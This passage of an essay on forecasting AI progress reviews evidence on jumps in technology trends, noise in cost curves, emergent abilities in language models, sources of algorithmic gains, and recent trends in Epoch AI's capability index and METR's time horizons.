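The researchers found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends they studied, but they treat this as a loose upper limit for technology in general because they went looking for jumps. The figure also leaves out some jumps, because they examined some trends for only part of their history and required a clear earlier trend, which excludes jumps from times with poor records. For example, they did not count the printing press as a large, robust jump, though the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 soon after its invention.

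Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the sample. He then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%. Because of that guess, the 8% is much less certain than the sample of 50 makes it look.

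Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgment. This let him include technologies that nobody has good numbers for, but he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. A researcher at AI Impacts pointed out that some entries were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms, and that a broad field has more places for a jump to occur. Sempere checked his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of his technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, but eight cases are too few to tell whether the true share is nearer 8% or 32%.

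Another reader objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight somebody can find a metric on which any development was continuous. He thought it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond, as the arrival of large foreign ships was for Tokugawa Japan. That is the right question for a government that doesn't follow the technology, but someone forecasting AI from its benchmarks needs to know how often trends that people were tracking have broken.

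### The noise in ordinary trends

Most of the surprises a forecaster meets will be much smaller than the ones AI Impacts was looking for. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far ordinary trends wander. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost in year $t$ is

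$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is random noise. This is a random walk with drift. Each year's progress starts from wherever the last year ended, so the technology never has to return to its old trend line.

The random walk treats a surprise as a lasting jump in level. The usual alternative assumes a fixed trend line, to which progress returns after each surprise. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially a few years ahead. This is evidence against assuming that a pause will follow each fast year.

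They also found that surprises tended to continue. In their fuller model, an unexpected gain is followed by another the next year, 25% to 63% as large, depending on how they estimate it. For the 60-unit index, a follow-on gain of this size would cut the time left after a level jump from four years to about 3.4 to 3.8. Some of this effect may be an artefact, since many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging makes neighbouring years look more alike. Allowing for follow-on gains improved their forecasts by only a few percent.

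To test the model, they pretended to be at some date in the past, estimated the pace from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast up to twenty years ahead. They did this more than 6,000 times. If a forecaster has $m$ yearly changes to learn from and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the basic model predicts an average squared error of

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

measured in units of the estimated yearly noise, squared. The first term in the brackets is the noise that builds up over the years. The second comes from getting the pace wrong, and it grows faster. The two are equal when $\tau=m$, so someone who extrapolates as far forward as her data go back owes half of her squared error to not knowing the pace. With five yearly changes, a typical error is five times as large ten years ahead as it is one year ahead. The real errors grew with time much as the formula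 predicts, but their squares were about twice as large, which is why Farmer and Lafond added the follow-on gains.

One forecast of solar panel prices used 33 yearly price changes, which averaged a fall of about 10%. It still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Its parameters imply that the 2030 price would most likely be around 18% of the 2013 price, with a 95% range from 2% to about 140%.

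Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, the yearly noise was roughly three quarters of a year's progress, plus a small constant. The forecaster with the 60-unit index had to guess the noise, but she can use this pattern to estimate it. If she expects 10 units a year, the noise should be nearly 8, and a gain of 20 should raise her estimate of the pace only to about 11.3.

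The same relationship gives a rough margin of error for an AI timeline. Suppose a forecaster has seven years of data, about as much as METR has for time horizons, and the trend reaches a milestone in five years. If AI is like these technologies, her forecast of the level at that date will typically be off by two to three years' worth of progress. Time horizons have grown faster than any of the 53 costs fell, so this estimate extrapolates beyond the data behind the relationship. It also doesn't include uncertainty about where on the trend the milestone lies.

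Farmer and Lafond's choice of data probably makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they were. They dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster halfway through the record wouldn't have known which ones to drop.

Forecasting from a variable other than time may not help much. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared it with extrapolation over time and found that in the vast majority of cases the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI forecasters who extrapolate from effective compute instead of dates could have the same problem.

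Farmer and Lafond found little sign that extreme errors were more common than their model predicted. This is consistent with AI Impacts, which found roughly one large, robust jump per thousand years of a trend. The 53 series contain about a thousand years of data in total, so at that rate they should contain about one such jump.

### Which rates apply to AI

The chance that a trend *ever* jumps is a poor guide to whether it will jump in the next few years. At a rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a jump is 1% within ten years and takes about 385 years to reach 32%. Using 32% as the probability of a large jump before a milestone ten years away would overstate it by a factor of about thirty.

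Sempere found that big discontinuities took 88 years on average to appear, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later. He turned this into a chance of roughly 1% a year. But the average includes only technologies that did jump, and nobody knows in advance that AI is one of them. He therefore multiplied the 1% by his 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump, and got 0.1% a year. For AI he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which gives 0.6% a year, but said he hadn't made these adjustments in a principled way.

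AI also makes far more progress in a year than most of these technologies did, so a jump of a given number of years is a much larger improvement in AI. If time horizons double every seven months, a century of progress is 171 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon by a 52-digit number. Even a ten-year jump would mean a time horizon about 140,000 times as long as the trend predicts. One of Sempere's readers calculated that if a secret government project had spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, it would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

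Jumps are easier to compare as multiples of the old record. Four of the five events in the table beat the old record by a factor of 2.7 to 5. If AI time horizons double every seven months, a jump of that size would equal 10 to 16 months of progress. The first intercontinental missile cut the fastest delivery of a weapon from Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes, a factor of 35, which would equal three years of progress. A jump as large as the one from nuclear weapons would equal about six and a half years. By this conversion, AI could have a jump of historic size without gaining a decade, although a task five times as long isn't really equivalent to a ship five times as heavy.

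Across AI Impacts' trends, an average of 14% of progress came from large, robust jumps, a figure that also doesn't depend directly on the calendar. It is fairly close to the earlier example, in which rare large advances supplied a fifth of the progress and most of the variance. The share is probably too high for technology in general, because of how AI Impacts chose its cases.

The frequency of jumps also depends on the type of metric. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each in Grace's data, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The costs that Farmer and Lafond studied are closer to what buyers care about, and they behaved like ordinary noisy trends. A benchmark of one skill is more like a feature, while the Automated Coder milestone depends on how useful AI is to a company overall. The historical record therefore gives more reason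 to expect jumps in single benchmarks than in progress towards that milestone.

Only two of AI Impacts' trends were about AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend in error rates, but that trend was based on only two years of earlier results. AlexNet had a larger effect by persuading much of the field to switch to neural networks, which the 2012 error rate doesn't reflect.

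## Experiments on whether AI abilities appear suddenly

Researchers can also look for jumps in AI directly, by training many models and recording when each ability appears. Most of this work is on language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A model's loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69.

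Average loss falls with training compute along a very regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted one to small Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models:

$$\text{loss}=1.9+86.2\,C^{-0.093}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. No model can remove the 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by about 19%. Curves like this have held over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute.

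In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases where abilities didn't improve as steadily as the loss. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), then improved sharply. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

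Progress on one task seemed to have stalled when even the largest GPT-3 model could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. The 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM later did better than chance without such a redesign.

### All-or-nothing scoring

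If a ten-token answer gets a point only when every token is right, it is like the earlier tasks in which every step must work. A model that gets each token right with probability $p$ gets the point with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
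| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last column hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would most likely score zero, and a researcher might conclude that they lacked the ability altogether.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most reported cases of sudden improvement result from how researchers score the answers. They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Performance improved suddenly with model size when they counted only exact answers, but smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right. Gaps between model sizes also contributed to the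 apparent jump. The largest of the four models they could test had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They could rescore only models whose outputs were available, so they didn't show that 92% of the jumps disappear under other rules. The figure would also be less striking if most of the tests used those two rules anyway.

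The jump still matters to someone who needs all ten tokens to be right. A smoother score gives a forecaster earlier warning, but only to a limited extent. Wei and colleagues checked six of their emergent tasks and found that the loss on the right answers was already improving while accuracy was still flat. But they couldn't tell from this how large a model had to be before accuracy rose sharply.

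Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct choice on MMLU, a score that can rise by any amount. This probability still began to improve only after the model's general loss had dropped below a certain level.

### Sudden changes during training

The best-understood case is grokking, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally. Researchers train a small network on clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2) and hold back some of the sums. The network soon memorises the training sums but does no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the held-back sums rises sharply.

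Researchers who analysed the inner workings of such networks found that they had learned a general method based on trigonometry. The parts that carry out this method had grown gradually throughout the flat period. Accuracy jumped once these parts outweighed the memorised answers and the memorising parts faded. Progress was therefore smooth by some measure, but researchers had to study the finished network to learn what to measure. Grokking experiments also train networks repeatedly on tiny datasets, and nobody has shown that their numerical results carry over to large language models.

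Induction heads do appear in ordinary language models. An attention head is a part of a Transformer that computes how much weight to give each earlier token. An induction head is an attention head that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. After the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. In one set of models, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During that period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

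To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, researchers changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form. Single-layer models, which normally never learn to use context this way, then learned to do so, and deeper models learned it earlier. This is fairly strong evidence for a real change inside the model, although Barez and colleagues note that many heads improving gradually can together produce a sharp change.

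All this is sudden in *training* time, though, which matters for timelines because the public sees only finished models, released months apart. If every new model forms induction heads early in training, the change never shows up as a jump between releases. For a jump to appear in calendar time, one generation of models must finish training without an ability that the next generation has.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

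Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for abilities to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. In their model, knowledge comes in separate units, which a network either has or lacks. Some units are useful all the time and others very rarely, and networks learn the most useful ones first. If the $k$-th most common unit is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the loss that remains after the first $n$ units is proportional to

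$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

which is a smooth power law like the one for real models. With $\alpha=1$, the loss left after $n$ units is roughly $1/n$. Learning the thousandth unit removes about a thousandth of what is left, too little for anyone to notice on the curve. On the few examples that need that unit, the model goes from failing to succeeding.

A general index can therefore rise evenly while a milestone that depends on one rare skill arrives without warning. Companies can also change the order in which skills arrive, since adding training data for a rare skill makes it more common in the data, and the model should then learn it sooner.

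The evidence for the model is decent but incomplete. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on artificial datasets and tentatively found that the units in a language model roughly follow the predicted distribution. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how loss falls as networks get larger, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training. A 2026 study that Barez and colleagues describe provides more direct support. It grouped training examples whose losses fell at the same time and found concepts that the network had learned abruptly without a visible sudden drop in the average loss.

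### Luck

A network starts training with random numbers, which depend on a value called a seed. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell an effect of size from an effect of the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small Transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

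At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it. Single-layer models never succeeded, however wide they were. At three layers success suddenly became possible, but most models still failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually as size increased further.

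Suppose 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of models learn an ability at five successive sizes. A company that trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size. Another company might get it at the second size by luck. This matters for a milestone that arrives as soon as *any* company reaches it. If four companies each train one model of the second size, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%.

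Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups in real language models. Training these from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last layer and continued training, 80 times for each mixture of data. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the data, the model with half a billion parameters learned to answer them in only some runs, while the model with 1.5 billion learned to in every run. This was a modest achievement, since much of the difference between the groups was whether the model had learned to give its answer in the multiple-choice format.

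*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training and ten training runs for each size, each with a different random seed. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the ability appeared abruptly and at a different time in each run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, and larger models generally succeeded earlier.

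The researchers then transplanted the attention patterns of 16 heads from a model that had just acquired an ability into the copy saved immediately before. This alone recovered most of the improvement. In an artificial task where they knew the correct pattern in advance, they nudged the model's attention towards it, and the model learned smoothly and almost at once. The long wait before an ability appears seems to come from searching for a pattern that helps little until the model has nearly all of it. If so, a better architecture could make the wait much shorter.

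Luck probably matters less for broader abilities than for the single examples Baherwani and colleagues tested, where one missing pattern can determine the result. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of training runs in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages regardless of the random seed, though a few runs differed substantially.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

The most practical method so far for predicting when an ability will appear comes from Snell and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise. If researchers train a model further on examples of a task, the ability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they use, the weaker the model can be. Researchers can measure this shift with different amounts of data, then extrapolate to zero examples to estimate when the ability will appear in models without this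 extra training. Using only small models, Snell and colleagues could tell whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so this gives roughly a year's warning. It works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test. A forecaster could use it to predict whether next year's models will pass a particular coding test, but it would be much harder to use for the Automated Coder milestone, because nobody has a set of training examples for that.

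Other researchers hope to spot an ability forming inside a network before it affects behaviour. In some language models, the attention patterns that support grammar appear before the models improve on grammar tests. But Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the demonstrations are retrospective. Researchers learned what to look for from the finished model and then found it in earlier copies, which is much easier than giving advance warning.

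### Where better algorithms came from

All these experiments measure what happens as models grow or train for longer. Gundlach and colleagues instead tested whether a few inventions supply most of the improvement in algorithms. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components, such as the method for encoding each word's position, with older versions. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

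Most of the innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5. Together, including the switch from LSTM networks to Transformers, they cut it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so some of the innovations must partly do the same job. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total was less than 100. An earlier statistical study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

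Most of the gap may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the loss of Transformers falls faster. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM. The number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute $C$ is therefore proportional to

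$$C^{\,0.093/0.067-1}\approx C^{0.39},$$

which grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in $C$. In their experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. By contrast, a Transformer with the older components improved with scale almost as quickly as the modern one.

The other innovation that depended on scale was a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Under the rule OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule would increase both about tenfold for the same increase in compute. The older rule was mistaken, and following it wastes more compute as developers scale up.

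Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gains look like this:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm.)

The total is uncertain. The largest Transformers in the experiment had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments ran on eight graphics chips for three days. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticized an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues report that changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total to anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000, even if the curve still has to pass through their measurements.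 Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than theirs. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total is more robust than the total itself, because it holds across these variations.

### One smooth rate or a few large steps

Before this, researchers usually estimated progress in algorithms by fitting a steady exponential rate to data on published models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an earlier review by Grace, which found that improvements in fields such as chess and physics simulation formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Estimates for language models are mostly several-fold a year, but their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch AI author, who also worked on the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts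 that he was clearly wrong to assume all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

Progress can look smooth even when it comes from a few large inventions. If compute grows steadily, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows steadily too, even if nobody invents anything after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of modern models, all using the same algorithm, rises about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. A researcher who fits a line to the first series would mistake the combined effect of one invention and growing compute for constant innovation.

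The Transformer also blurs the distinction between a level jump and a change of pace. It was a single idea, but the logarithm of the removable loss has fallen about 40% faster ever since for the same growth in compute. Another idea of that kind would justify a lasting change to the forecast pace of progress. Developers might not recognise it at first, because an algorithm that scales better can look unimpressive, or even worse than the old one, in a small test.

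If algorithms depend on scale, a burst of good ideas could also take years to have its full effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, even if automated researchers produced a leap in algorithms, AI would improve only as fast as companies could add chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* more cautiously suggests that scale dependence can support arguments for or against a rapid feedback loop in software, depending on one's other assumptions.

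Scale can't explain everything. Epoch AI notes that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a likelier reason. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the role of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models on combinations of published recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes.

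Gundlach and colleagues probably could not have found this, because they measured loss on a fixed dataset. Patel and Han did not test any LSTMs, since their oldest recipe was already a Transformer. The two results are therefore compatible. Data also seems to have improved more steadily than architecture, through better filtering and larger collections, although one newer dataset did much worse than its predecessor on these benchmarks. When Patel and Han combined the newest recipe with the newest data, they found a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. That is about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give.

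### From small models to the frontier

Nobody trains a frontier model 200 times with different seeds, so we don't know how much frontier models' abilities depend on luck. The larger Pythia models reliably learned to repeat sequences, but they were large only relative to that task. Luck could still matter for an ability that is just coming within a frontier model's reach, as it did for the smallest Pythia models, some of which learned to repeat sequences while others never did.

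Experiments on small models show that abilities can appear suddenly even when loss falls smoothly, and that a score can stay flat while a model steadily improves. They provide much less evidence about how often important abilities will appear suddenly. Doing a researcher's job presumably takes thousands of learned skills, so small jumps in individual skills should average out unless a few of those skills are indispensable.

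Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which improvements matter for large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, because they have so little capacity to spare for useless information. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that tests on small models can't measure.

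Nearly all this work concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from letting models reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, which is close to o1-mini's jump of a little under two years on Epoch AI's index.

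## Measured trends in frontier models

Most evidence on how frontier models improve comes from testing the few that companies release. The two most useful series are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. Both have risen faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on the comparison's start date and the tasks included.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

To use its formula, Epoch AI has to estimate every model's place on the scale and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models can be placed on one scale only because the sets of benchmarks they were tested on overlap. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2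 show how benchmarks 1 and 3 compare. The researchers therefore dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

Scores determine only the gaps between models and benchmarks, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. On the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, so a leap can look large or small depending on the measure. The same applies to this index, where a steady rise in points means steady progress on its own scale, but another reasonable scale could show progress speeding up or slowing down.

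A single overall score also hides what a model is good at. Claude models scored higher than the fitted formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and lower than it predicted on a benchmark with images. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has 166 points overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering.

### Faster progress from 2024

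Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, it found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning.

Progress within the earlier period was uneven, though. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. Over the next thirteen months, the best score rose by less than two points. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and GLaM's could be anywhere from 89 to 116. But even at 116, the pace up to GPT-4 would have been about 8 points a year, followed by an almost flat year. So part of the speed-up in 2024 may have been the end of a slow period.

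The rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning is measured from GPT-4, at the beginning of that quiet stretch, which makes the old pace look slower. These models also improved faster over time, gaining 3.8 points in the fifteen months before June 2024 and 7.6 in the eight months after. Individual scores have margins of error of several points, so much of this speedup could be noise, but it suggests that reasoning wasn't the only thing that improved.

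GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the index. A forecaster who extrapolated from the quiet year alone would have expected about 131 by September 2026, and one who extrapolated a trend of 8 points a year would have expected about 147.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of four measures (the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks), a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up.

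The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so reasoning brought both a level jump and a change of pace. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well, so we can't tell from this test whether a forecaster should now extend a straight line or an accelerating curve.

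The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. A single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. Still, the three measures that sped up consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning. Progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way.

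The index's pace of growth has not changed again since September 2024. Growth of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score of 136.6 would give 164.6 two years later, within two points of GPT-6 Astra's score.

### How time horizons have grown

METR's estimate for a model comes from the curve

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time $t$, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR then fits a straight line to $\log h$ against release dates, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

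| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

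(The first four rows are estimates from January 2026. METR corrected a modelling mistake that March, so its later figures for the same models may differ.)

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest time-horizon measurement, from METR's November 2026 update. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

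Time horizons doubled about every seven months until sometime in 2024 and have doubled about every four months since. The exact rate depends on the tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This was largely because the new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

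Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

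This probably exaggerated the burst of progress in late 2024. Time horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling every 80 days, mostly across the easy range. But the flat range can't explain the later growth, which was all above 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to GPT-6 Astra's working week, time horizons doubled about every three and a half months.

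The human times also contain errors. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task, ignores those who failed, and guesses a time when nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raises time horizons by 28–47%, and that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

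The index and the time horizons show similar trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a fairly close straight-line relation between a model's place on the index and the logarithm of its time horizon. Each additional point on the published index corresponds to a time horizon about 17% longer. A gain of eight points a year therefore corresponds to a doubling every 6.7 months, and 15 points a year to a doubling every 3.6 months, close to METR's trends before and after 2024. This agreement makes the measurements more credible, but both rely heavily on programming and other work with checkable answers, so they could be misleading in the same direction.

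### What long time horizons leave out

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit. METR published its next results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using new tasks that would take people far longer.

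A success rate of 50% is also too low for most jobs. If $\beta=1$ in METR's curve, a model's 80% time horizon is a quarter of its 50% time horizon, and its 99% time horizon is one ninety-ninth. A model with a 16-hour time horizon would be 80% reliable on four-hour tasks and 99% reliable only on ten-minute ones. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It does find that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring higher reliability means reaching a given time horizon later, but doesn't necessarily mean slower growth.

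The tasks are cleaner than ordinary work because each one is self-contained, has a clear goal, and produces a result that a program can score. The task times come from skilled people who don't know the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code may need much less time for the same job.

METR's November update included work that depends on judgment, and models did badly at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models tried to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were tried on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index,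 met the standard it sets for employees.

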